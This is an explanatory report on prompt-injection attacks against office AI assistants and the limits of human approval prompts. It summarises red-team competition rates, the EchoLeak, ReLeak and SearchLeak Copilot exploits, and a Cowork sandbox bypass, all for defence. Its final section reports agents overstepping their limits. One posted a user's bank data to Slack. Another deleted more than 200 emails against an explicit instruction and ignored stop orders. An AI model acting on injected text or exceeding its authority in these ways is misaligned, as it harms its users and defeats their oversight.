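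Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times (3.2% of attempts) and had some success against every model. The success rate was 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It was 1.3% against Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5. Attackers eventually beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

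Attacks succeeded most often in tool use, at 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for operating a computer and 2.5% for coding. An assistant that handles supplier email mostly uses tools, so good results in coding may not apply to it.

The rates also leave out attacks that did harm but left a clue in the reply. The most resistant models, including Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, took the harmful action in 1 to 3% of attempts. When Opus 4.5 did so, its reply passed the second judge about 24% of the time, compared with about 53% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A clerk who sees something odd in the reply can call the supplier and undo some of the damage, but she has no reason to check if the assistant hides a deadline and sends her a normal-looking summary.

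The attackers had advantages that real attackers would usually lack. They could see the conversation so far, knew exactly which action they had to cause, and could watch the agent's response and try again. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their figures as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. A real attacker, though, can send a second email that builds on the first, which the competition didn't allow. All 13 models date from 2025, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer ones.

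### What a 0.5% success rate means over 200 attempts

A success rate of 0.5% is low for one email, but an attacker can send many. If each attempt succeeds with a probability of 0.005, whatever happened to the others, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is:

1 − (1 − 0.005)^200 ≈ 0.63

The attacker has about a 63% chance of getting through, having passed 50% after 139 attempts. Against a model with Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 8.5%, the chance passes 50% after eight attempts.

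However, real attempts aren't independent, because success depends heavily on how the attacker words the text. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks. Against the Claude and GPT models, an attack that had succeeded once succeeded again on the same model at least half the time.

Suppose that one hostile email in a hundred works half the time and the other 99 never work. The average success rate is still 0.5%, but the attacker's chances now depend on what they send:

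- 200 different emails have a 63% chance of at least one success, as before.
- 200 copies of one untested email have about a 1% chance, because the email is probably one of the 99 that never work.
- Two copies of an email that the attacker already knows to be one of the good ones have a 75% chance.

An attacker can get into that last position by buying a Copilot licence and practising on their own account. Attacks that work on one model can also work on others. Those that worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against each of the other models 44 to 81% of the time, but none that worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B succeeded against Opus 4.5. One participant wrote 63 slightly different versions of a single template, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

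The number of hostile emails a firm receives is a poor guide to its risk, because one email from a skilled attacker, or from someone who has copied that attacker's template, could well succeed where two hundred clumsy ones might fail. Copying can also help the defence, since a vendor that recognises a template may be able to block it for all its customers at once.

### The argument that some attacks will always work

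In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue that the usual picture of prompt injection as an instruction hidden in data misses the harder attacks. Suppose a supplier emails to ask for a deposit and mentions that the purchasing manager has already approved it. The sentence about the manager is a claim, not an instruction. The assistant should prepare the payment if the claim is true, but an attacker making the same claim falsely could send an identical email.

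Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian base their account on contextual integrity, philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. Those norms depend on five things: the sender, the receiver, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the conditions under which it may be shared. They apply the same five to an agent's actions. An attacker can make an inappropriate action look appropriate by falsifying any of them, for example by forging the sender or inventing a permission.

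The proof compares two situations that the agent cannot tell apart. In one, the action is right, and in the other, an attacker has made the situation look the same. Since the agent has the same information in both, it must act with the same probability, *p*, so it obeys the attacker with probability *p* and refuses the honest supplier with probability 1 − *p*. These two error probabilities add up to 1, so the agent can reduce one only by increasing the other. Better training can't help, because the email doesn't contain the fact that would show which situation the agent is in.

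Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested an email assistant that could send messages. In each of 150 scenarios, the user had asked only for something like a summary, so any message the assistant sent was unauthorised. A second model played the attacker and rewrote its email after each failure, with up to 15 tries in each of three separate runs. The assistant, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, sent an unauthorised message in 96.7% of the scenarios. With unrefined emails, the figure was 0.67%. The attacker's first email was enough in 61.4% of cases.

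The emails that worked best on Sonnet 4.6 also worked unchanged on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%. In the most common type of attack, the model failed to distinguish the user's own words from words that an email attributed to her. Sonnet 4.6 identified an unrefined email as an injection but treated a refined version of the same email as an instruction from the user.

This experiment is directly relevant to assistants that act for their users, because it measured whether the assistant sent something. But any message counted as a successful attack, even a harmless acknowledgement. The attacking model could also read the assistant's standing instructions, and the assistant could send messages without anyone's approval.

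The best reply is to accept the proof and question how often it applies. The proof requires two situations that still look the same after every available check, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian concede that they haven't shown that such a pair will always exist. A forged message from the clerk is a poor example, because the mail system has a record of what she sent. The assistant's software could check that record, or accept permission only from the window where she types her instructions. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* similarly recommends separating trusted instructions from outside content and using cryptographic proof of origin where feasible. Proof of origin could show that the hinge supplier's account sent an email, but not that the manager approved the deposit.

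A firm can also decide which of the two errors it prefers. If the assistant never acts on a claim it can't verify, some honest suppliers will have to wait for a clerk. That delay matters little for a deposit. It would matter more for an agent that is supposed to work alone for weeks, since it would keep stopping to ask. The "always" in the title is therefore too strong for a purchasing assistant with a narrow job, but the argument is serious for the more independent agents that vendors now sell.

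Clear instructions can help with part of the problem. In another test, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian used 100 email threads in which a colleague asked for an internal task the user had authorised and a message to an outside contact that she hadn't authorised. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of the threads, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had stated that external messages needed her sign-off, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 never wrote to the outsider, and GPT-5.2 did in 12% of the threads. The threads contained no forged permission, so the test doesn't show whether the rule would hold if someone forged the sign-off. But the clerk can add that rule to her standing instruction in one sentence.

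### When the attacker steers the advice

Some attacks work without the assistant doing anything its user hasn't approved. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (October 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues studied proactive agents, which make suggestions without waiting for a request. The attacker in their tests is a provider that controls only the text attached to its own product. It can't see the user's data and gains no permissions. It uses the text to direct the agent to favour the product, connect it with what the agent knows about the user's needs, and offer help with the next step.

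A hinge supplier could hide instructions for the assistant in its catalogue. The supplier doesn't know that the workshop ran out of hinges last month, but the clerk's assistant has that information. The assistant might cite the shortage as a reason to choose this supplier's express delivery contract, then offer to prepare the paperwork. Everything it tells the clerk could be true, and she would make the final decision herself.

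Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 as the assistant and had six different models play the user. They compared neutral product text with the attacker's text in three test environments:

| Environment | Users who chose the attacker's product, neutral text | Users who chose it, attacker's text |
|---|---|---|
| PARE | 9.5% | 86.9% |
| TGL | 15.9% | 62.8% |
| ProPerSim | 27.0% | 60.6% |

The personal reasons accounted for most of the effect. In PARE, with GPT-5 also playing the user, 43.8% of simulated users chose the product when the text only told the agent to favour it. Adding the instruction to use personal reasons raised this to 79.9%, while adding offers of help instead lowered it to 34.0%. When Wang and colleagues replayed the conversations with a product configuration that didn't match the user's needs, the simulated users rejected it every time, however long the explanation was.

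A clerk who has bought hinges for fifteen years may be harder to persuade than a language model playing a customer, so these percentages don't predict what would happen in an office. The tests also covered only products that met the user's core requirements, and the attack worked less well for products worse than their competitors. Still, the tests show a danger that permissions and approvals don't address, because the clerk may read and understand the whole preview and then approve what the supplier wanted.

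### Attacks on Microsoft's products

Commercial assistants have defences that laboratory agents may lack, but researchers have repeatedly got past Microsoft's. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Ravia (2025) described an attack on the Copilot chatbot that his team at Aim Security had found. The security company Varonis disclosed another, SearchLeak, in June 2026 (explained in The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*). PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* covers a flaw in Cowork itself. On 3 December 2026, Cato Networks, which Ravia's team is now part of, disclosed three more attacks on Copilot in Simonovich (2026), *ReLeak*.

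| Attack | What the user had to do | What could leak | When Microsoft fixed it | Known misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Ask Copilot an ordinary question | Anything in Copilot's context, including emails, files and chat history | By 11 June 2025 | None, according to Microsoft |
| SearchLeak | Click one link to a genuine Microsoft address | Emails, calendar entries and files | By June 2026 | None, according to Microsoft |
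| Cowork sandbox flaw | Use a skill from the internet | Emails, files, chat history and data from plugins | By 19 August 2026 | Unclear |
| ReLeak | Ask Copilot an ordinary question | Confidential data that Copilot could reach, including email | 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026 | None that Cato knows of |

EchoLeak and ReLeak are the clearest failures of the input assumption. The attacker sent an email, which the user didn't have to open. Copilot fetched it while answering a question, and text from outside the firm then controlled what Copilot did with the firm's internal data. A user could have followed the usage policy in full and still lost the firm's data. Ravia believes that neither administrator settings nor changes in users' behaviour could have prevented EchoLeak.

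*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes how the three ReLeak attacks sent data out through an image address, a link in a document that Copilot had created, and program code that Copilot ran. Each attack used something Copilot could do besides writing text. Microsoft blocked all three routes, but the last fix came at least twelve weeks after Cato had reported the flaw. Cato attributes the underlying weakness to Copilot's inability to reliably tell outside content from legitimate instructions, which blocking one route doesn't fix.

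SearchLeak used a link instead of a document, and Copilot treated text in the web address as if the user had typed it. The stolen emails could have included one-time login codes, which often stay valid for several minutes. Varonis had already found a similar one-click attack on the personal version of Copilot, and Microsoft patched that flaw in January 2026.

The Cowork flaw concerned the sandbox, a closed environment where the assistant runs code and which is supposed to block connections to untrusted servers. In PromptArmor's demonstration, a user asks Cowork to compare two documents using a skill found online. The skill produces the comparison, but it also connects to the attacker's server, takes commands from it and returns data. Clicking the stop button didn't end the attack, because programs already running in the background continued. Employers therefore can't always count on staff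 to stop an attack by interrupting the assistant.

PromptArmor had come closer to unauthorised sending in May, when its attack made Cowork message its own user without approval. According to PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, users had no setting to make Cowork ask first. The attack worked in all five trials, and PromptArmor separately confirmed that it worked with Claude Opus 4.7. The hostile text took up five lines of an 81-line skill file. PromptArmor presented this as a risk in the product's design and didn't report a fix.

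Attackers in the competition had a single turn, but an attacker may be able to adapt during the conversation. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) demonstrated a malicious document that opened a live channel into a user's Copilot session after the user asked a question about the document. The attacker could then send a prompt, read the answer and decide what to ask next.

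These cases show that outside text can steer a commercial assistant despite its vendor's defences. They can't be used to estimate how often that happens, because researchers publish successful attacks and rarely count failed ones. The lack of known misuse is mildly reassuring because Microsoft runs the servers and can look for signs that a particular flaw was exploited, but the victims would have seen little or nothing unusual.

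These cases also mostly involve data leaking out. In none of them did an assistant accept a split delivery or change an order sheet on an attacker's instructions. The evidence that an assistant could be made to take such actions comes from laboratory tests, including the one in which the email assistant sent unauthorised messages. The attacks on the Copilot chatbot needed extra technical flaws because it had no straightforward way to send data to an outsider, whereas Cowork can send email as part of its normal work. If an attacker steers Cowork, the main safeguard is the user's approval, and a clerk who has relaxed her rule for when it must ask her has removed that safeguard.

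### What training and filtering achieve

A vendor can train the model to resist hostile text, filter the text before the model reads it, or redesign the whole system, as CaMeL and FIDES do.

Training seems to have made a large difference. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their collection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% on its successor Gemini 3 Pro, and 2.5% on Opus 4.5. Anthropic's latest models withstood all 720 attempts in the evaluation of its coding assistant.

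That is a very good result, but it doesn't show that the true success rate is zero. If the attempts were independent, an attack that succeeds about 0.4% of the time would still have a 5% chance of failing all 720 times. At that rate, an attacker who made 200 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once.

A more capable model isn't necessarily safer. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between models' scores on a difficult science test and their resistance to attack, and it could have been due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores, but attackers succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. The developer's training methods seem to matter more, so a buyer should ask for results from attack tests on the product itself, preferably with attacks delivered by email.

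Training can also teach a model to resist obvious attacks without teaching it to stay within what its user asked for. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared Meta's Llama 3.3 with SecAlign, a version of the same model trained to resist prompt injection. The user had asked the assistant only to read her email, but Llama replied to 49.8% of ordinary emails that contained no false claim of permission, and SecAlign replied to 85.1%. In a separate test with 4,300 hostile messages, neither model sent anything, but SecAlign warned the user about only 54.6% of them, compared with 89.8% for Llama. These results come from older models and a single training method.

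The source of the text also matters. Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts in the competition, yet the later Opus 4.7 followed PromptArmor's five lines, likely in part because they were in a skill file, which exists to give the assistant instructions. A model trained to ignore instructions in email may still follow those in a skill that a user downloaded from a stranger's website.

A filter is usually a separate program, often a small model, that checks incoming text for signs of an attack. Microsoft has one for Copilot, but both EchoLeak and ReLeak got past it. According to Ravia, filtering is hard because instructions meant for an assistant can look just like instructions meant for an employee, and because developers have few good examples of real attacks to train a filter on.

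Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard filter on 8,400 emails. Half claimed that the assistant had permission to act, and the other half were nearly identical but lacked that claim. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the filters scored 0.43 and 0.59. The test was a little unfair, because Meta built them to recognise openly hostile commands and none of the emails contained any. Such filters may well stop crude attacks, and a firm has little reason to turn them off.

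A stricter filter can also hold back honest emails, which in purchasing are full of requests. If it wrongly held back 1% of them, a clerk who gets twenty supplier emails a day would have about one a week delayed until somebody released it. That is probably tolerable. A filter that stopped every email claiming that somebody had approved something would hold back much more of her ordinary work.

Employers can't fix the input assumption by telling staff to give the assistant only trustworthy material, because the assistant now reads their email before they do. The clerk can, and probably should, limit her trigger to one named contact at the hinge supplier. But the trigger only controls which emails start a task. Once the task is running, the assistant searches the rest of her mailbox for the order number and may find an email from someone else who has put that number in the subject line.

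## Do people catch wrong actions when asked to approve them?

If a supplier's email misleads the assistant, or the assistant makes its own mistake, the purchasing clerk's approval is often the last check before the result leaves the firm. Usage policies written for drafting tools relied on much the same check by telling staff to read the output before using it.

An approval check can fail because no prompt appears, because the clerk approves the prompt without reading it, or because the prompt she reads doesn't show what is wrong. An employer should find out which is happening, because telling staff to read more carefully helps only if they are skipping prompts that would have shown the mistake.

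### When no prompt appears

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 failures in how people and AI systems worked together. In 60 of them, users had evidence that something was wrong but too little time to prevent the immediate consequence. At a financial services firm, someone got an agent to export 45,000 customer records by wording the request as routine administration. The agent didn't pause for approval, and the log recorded the export only after the data had left.

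Users have often turned off the approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the agent had automatic approval. Some users accept that risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

The largest figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026), 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

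Automatic approval also becomes more common with experience. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Anthropic describes this as a steady accumulation of trust, but acknowledges, in the text reposted as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that part of the increase may have come from users adjusting the settings to their preferences, since Claude Code asked about every action by default at the time.

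Fatigue is another possible explanation. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as a preference. A clerk who has approved fifty thank-you notes may just be tired of being asked, and hasn't necessarily decided that the assistant should send email without her approval.

### When nobody reads the prompt

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Careful reviewers could have a rate this high too, because if 99% of the proposed actions are fine, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. To find out whether people are checking, researchers have to plant some wrong actions and count how many of them users approve.

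Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on code in a test environment without knowing what the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Lack of knowledge can't easily explain that drop, since the testers presumably knew as much about commands late in a session as early on.

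The testers weren't risking their own projects, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic also used the result to promote an automatic check that replaces most of the approval prompts. But even allowing for both, a 13.6% catch rate is very low.

People did better in a study that was closer to office work. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated day of email, calendar and travel tasks. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of the seven and allowed 94.1% of the actions the tasks required. They spent about eight seconds on each action.

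How often people caught a wrong action depended heavily on the type of action. Only seven of the 34 approved a public post saying that the user was travelling, and about a third approved reading private messages or deleting an old timesheet. But 30 approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. The sentence accepting a split delivery is more like the airport call than the public post, because it looks like something a helpful assistant would do.

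People are even worse at noticing that an attacker has compromised their assistant. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people complete tasks such as answering email and choosing job candidates, using assistants that had been manipulated, for example through hidden instructions. Among participants who saw a single warning at the start, 8.6% noticed anything unusual. A reminder beside every answer raised this to 20%, and an alert that interrupted the work raised it to 25%. Technical experts did slightly worse than other users.

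People had trouble supervising automation long before language models. Decades ago, Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation": automating routine work leaves people to supervise the system but takes away the practice they need to step in when it fails. Later research found that reliable automation makes people complacent and that they tend to over-trust automated advice, which is called automation bias. People have had similar trouble with security warnings. For example, few phone users paid attention to or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app.

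### When the prompt leaves out the problem

Reading an approval prompt carefully doesn't help if the prompt looks harmless. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the prompt shows that the file contains raw invoice rows.

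Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Every volunteer made 12 decisions about email, documents and procurement, and half of the proposed actions broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Wrong actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
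| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The advantage of the one-sentence statement over the full log could be due to chance. The statement also depends on software to work out what the action would do. In a separate test, that software detected 89.2% of the violations.

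A similar prompt would help the clerk with the rival's confidential quotation. "This reply contains a price from another supplier's email" would show her where the price came from, which she can't see from the reply itself. A prompt wouldn't help with the split delivery, because the assistant has no information about how many hinges the workshop needs, so it can't warn her that 3,000 are too few.

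More detail can also give people false confidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that works in a web browser. In the first, one participant believed the agent's log when it listed three items added to a pizza order, though the browser showed only two. The researchers later designed a clearer display, which helped people find errors faster but did not make their final judgments meaningfully more accurate. Those who missed an error were also more confident that the agent was right.

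Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found the same overconfidence among 36 people who supervised a coding agent. Some of the agent's programs had a defect that the basic checks didn't detect. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five.

Programming skill affected how many defects the participants fixed, but experience with AI agents did not. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though each of those groups had only six or seven people. This supports leaving approval with the clerk and is a reason to worry when a colleague covers for her.

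### How much of this applies to office work

People are probably better at reviewing a single email than the coding results suggest. A programmer may have to approve a command like "python3 setup.py", which runs a file of instructions that the prompt doesn't show. The clerk sees a message in ordinary language, addressed to someone she knows, and probably gets fewer prompts in a day.

Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that people catch wrong actions somewhat more easily when the problem is visible in the action itself, such as a forbidden recipient. With the full log, participants approved 10 of 40 such actions, compared with 29 of 80 where the problem depended on earlier steps. People may also take more care over text that represents them. In *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025), participants who still felt in control of their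 email tended to review the AI's text and change it to suit their style and intentions.

Supervising an agent can make people more careful. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) covers web pages designed to manipulate customers, for example with misleading default options. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising an agent, although they paid less attention to the rest of the page.

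Mistakes can also be harder to fix in office work than in coding. Programmers can run tests and restore an earlier version of a file, but the clerk can't take back an email once the supplier has read it. There is also less evidence about offices, because most of the use that Anthropic measured in its earlier study was in coding, as the title of The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* suggests. The 97% approval rate and the growth of automatic approval show what people may do when prompts are frequent, but an employer can't use them to work out what share of supplier emails its purchasing staff will read.

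According to Blockchain News, Anthropic's earlier study found that new users interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users may be letting routine work run and stepping in when something looks wrong, which may be a better way to supervise than approving every step. A programmer watching the screen can do this, but a clerk can't if her event-driven task runs while she is at lunch.

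### Asking less often

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes approval of individual actions as "already showing strain", and lists alternatives such as reviewing the agent's plan before it starts. There is some evidence that people take plans more seriously, as Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections probably reflect a change of mind or a matter of taste, so the figure shows that people engage with plans, but not that they find the errors.

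*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this more directly with 248 people and six everyday tasks, including payments and travel bookings. Many participants trusted flawed plans that looked plausible. Editing helped with one payment task, where the plan combined two actions in one step and the agent missed a transaction. Nobody got a correct result with the original plan, while 10 to 13% did when they could edit it. But on the three tasks where the plan was good, editing made it worse on average.

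In another task the plan was sound, but the agent often chose the wrong travel itinerary while carrying it out. About 5% of participants got a correct result when the agent worked alone, and about 22% when they could step in along the way. Similarly, the clerk could approve a plan to answer the supplier, update the order sheet and book a call without learning that the reply would accept a split delivery.

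Long tasks may need a few checks along the way. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) compared checks at calculated points during a task with a single check at the end. The 48 participants finished 13.5% faster with the intermediate checks, and 39 of them preferred working that way. If a report on suppliers takes an hour to produce, the clerk might check the list of sources before the assistant starts comparing prices.

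Another option is to let users set rules in advance. In Yan's study, 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions that the assistant asked about. This group blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, fewer than people who were asked about every action, but felt just as much in control. An employer that wants a firm limit on payments should therefore set it centrally, because staff who write their own rules may mostly postpone the decision.

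Software can also review actions. In the study where testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89%. In October, Anthropic announced that it would make this check the default in most of its apps on several plans, including the Team plan for workplaces. An employer whose policy requires a person to approve each action has reason to look at that setting. The check looks for risky actions, such as destroying files or sending secrets outside the organisation, so it may not catch a polite email that accepts the wrong delivery.

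### Missed errors over a year

Even a good reviewer misses a noticeable number of errors if there are enough prompts. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a clerk gets 40 prompts a day, that 1% of the proposed actions are wrong, and that she catches 80% of those. Over 250 working days:

40 × 250 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.80) = 20 missed errors

The 80% is generous, since people caught 45% of the wrong actions with the ordinary prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study. At that rate, the clerk would miss 55 errors a year. Reading 40 prompts a day carefully, at 33 seconds each, would also take her 22 minutes.

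The firm could ask her about only ten actions a day and let the other 30 go ahead. Whether this helps depends on which prompts it removes and whether she reads the rest better. The numbers in the table are again illustrative. They are based on the same 100 wrong actions a year, and on the assumption that 90 of them would be among each day's ten riskiest actions.

| Prompts the clerk gets | Share she catches | Wrong actions she approves | Wrong actions without a prompt | Total missed in a year |
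|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 a day | 80% | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| All 40 a day, when she is tired | 50% | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| The 10 riskiest | 95% | 4.5 | 10 | 14.5 |
| The 10 riskiest, read no better than before | 80% | 18 | 10 | 28 |
| 10 chosen at random | 95% | 1.25 | 75 | about 76 |

With the ten riskiest prompts, she has to catch about 89% of the wrong actions for the firm to do better than before. The total also counts all errors equally, but a firm might accept a few more wrong meeting times in exchange for fewer wrong orders.

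*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes a similar argument using a model of a reviewer who gets tired. Beyond a certain point, asking the reviewer to approve more actions makes the outcome less safe, because each extra prompt uses up some of their attention. The result comes from modelling, so it doesn't show where that point is for a real clerk.

A firm can measure its own catch rate instead of assuming 80%. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the user notices. At the cabinet maker, a colleague could set up a pretend supplier with a test address and send the clerk's assistant one order a month designed to produce a wrong reply. Twelve tests a year won't give a precise rate, but if the clerk approves nine of the wrong replies, the firm shouldn't rely on her approval to keep its orders correct.

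## How assistants exceed their authority when nobody attacks them

The purchasing clerk's assistant could do things she never agreed to even if no supplier ever tried to trick it. Usage policies for drafting tools rest partly on the access assumption, that a tool is safe if it reaches only what its user may reach. An assistant that works with the clerk's permissions meets that condition. But those permissions cover fifteen years of email and every folder she has ever needed, while most of her requests concern one order.

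Access is what an account can open or change, and authority is what somebody has agreed to for a particular job. Suppose a firm gives a temp the keys to every filing cabinet and asks him to fetch a contract. He knows that the errand doesn't include the personnel files in the next drawer, although he couldn't learn that from the locks, since his keys open both drawers.

Office software mostly checks access and has no record of what the clerk wanted done. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a test of office agents, expresses the missing check as a subtraction:

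unauthorised changes = changes the agent made − changes the user authorised

The authorised changes include some routine bookkeeping that the request implies. But if the clerk asks the assistant to move this Thursday's call with the hinge supplier to eleven, and it moves the whole weekly series, she hasn't authorised the changes to the calls from next week onward. The calendar server accepts them all because she is allowed to move her own calls.

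### Old permissions and fast searches

Permissions have always been looser than firms intended. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) describes a comedy sketch in which an employee asks Copilot for help with her goals for the next quarter. Copilot finds a file named "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and suggests that she plan around losing her job in February.

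Brenda is an invented example of a real mechanism. Microsoft says Copilot shows users only data they already have permission to view. In many firms, users can view far more than anyone intended, because of sites open to the whole company, public links, and groups whose access nobody has reviewed in years. This is usually called oversharing, and Microsoft lists it among the most common risks of introducing Copilot.

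Sharing files too widely did little harm when finding anything took a long time. A curious clerk who opened one file a minute would need 1,000 hours, about half a working year, to get through a firm's shared drive of 60,000 files. An assistant can search them all for any request, however innocent. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity told John that the people who built permission systems relied on friction to deter the overly curious, but that "agents don't get frustrated or tired."

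Bargury also said his company had seen "many cases" of agents revealing important information to employees who shouldn't have had it. He gave no count, and Zenity sells software for monitoring agents, so his statement is better evidence that this happens than of how often it happens.

Arguably, leaving a payroll folder open to the whole firm was a mistake before anyone bought Copilot, and the firm should close it. Microsoft publishes a plan for doing so, and administrators can hide whole SharePoint sites from Copilot while they clean up. Restricting access works for Brenda's file but not for the rival supplier's confidential quotation, because the clerk needs it for her job.

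### When a confidential label failed

Some controls are meant to record authority separately from access. A firm can label an email "Confidential" and set a data loss prevention policy (a rule about where labelled material may go) that keeps Copilot from processing it. The user can still read the email.

When the rule works, Copilot can find such an email but won't reveal its contents. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test with a labelled message about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot Chat reported that it had found an internal reference to the project but couldn't disclose the details because of the label.

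For several weeks in early 2026, the rule didn't work everywhere. Customers reported on 21 January that Copilot Chat was summarising labelled emails. In an advisory dated 3 February, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels, and by 10 February it was rolling out a fix. Other folders don't seem to have been affected, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that sent messages presumably included whole threads, with what other people had written.

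The emails were in users' own folders, so the error didn't give anyone a new file to read, and an audit of permissions would have found nothing wrong. But the error overrode the firm's decision that Copilot shouldn't use certain material, even though its user could open it. The access assumption leaves out decisions of this kind. Because the error was in a chatbot, the user could at least read the summary before passing it on. Office365ITPros remarks that checking Sent Items seems like an easy test, and a firm that relies on labels to restrain an acting assistant should test them in every mail folder.

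### Three agents that did more than their users wanted

In early October 2026, the technology investor Shane Mac wrote that an AI agent had posted his personal bank balances under his name in his company's Slack, a workplace chat program. Tangermann (2026), in *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank*, identifies the agent as Grok Bot, a product of Elon Musk's AI company. The post was a "monthly financial audit" that detailed Mac's home gym, including the septic tank drains.

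Mac had connected the agent to his bank account, and it could post in the channel his executives used. Either connection might be sensible by itself, since an audit needs the bank data and an assistant at work needs the chat program, but Mac hadn't agreed to have his bank data posted in the chat. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack*, traces the leak to agents sharing one cloud computer, which suggests that separating the two jobs might have prevented it. The episode ended when Mac saw the post and confronted the agent, but his colleagues had already had a chance to read it. The agent apologised and said it was checking the channel and would delete the post if it was still there.

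The second case is stranger because the user had stated the limit explicitly. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected her main inbox to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and ended her instruction with "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, but it deleted more than 200 emails from her main one.

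Yue used her phone to order the agent to stop, but her orders, which Krebs on Security (2026) describes as frantic pleading, had no effect. She had to run to the computer where the agent was working to stop it.

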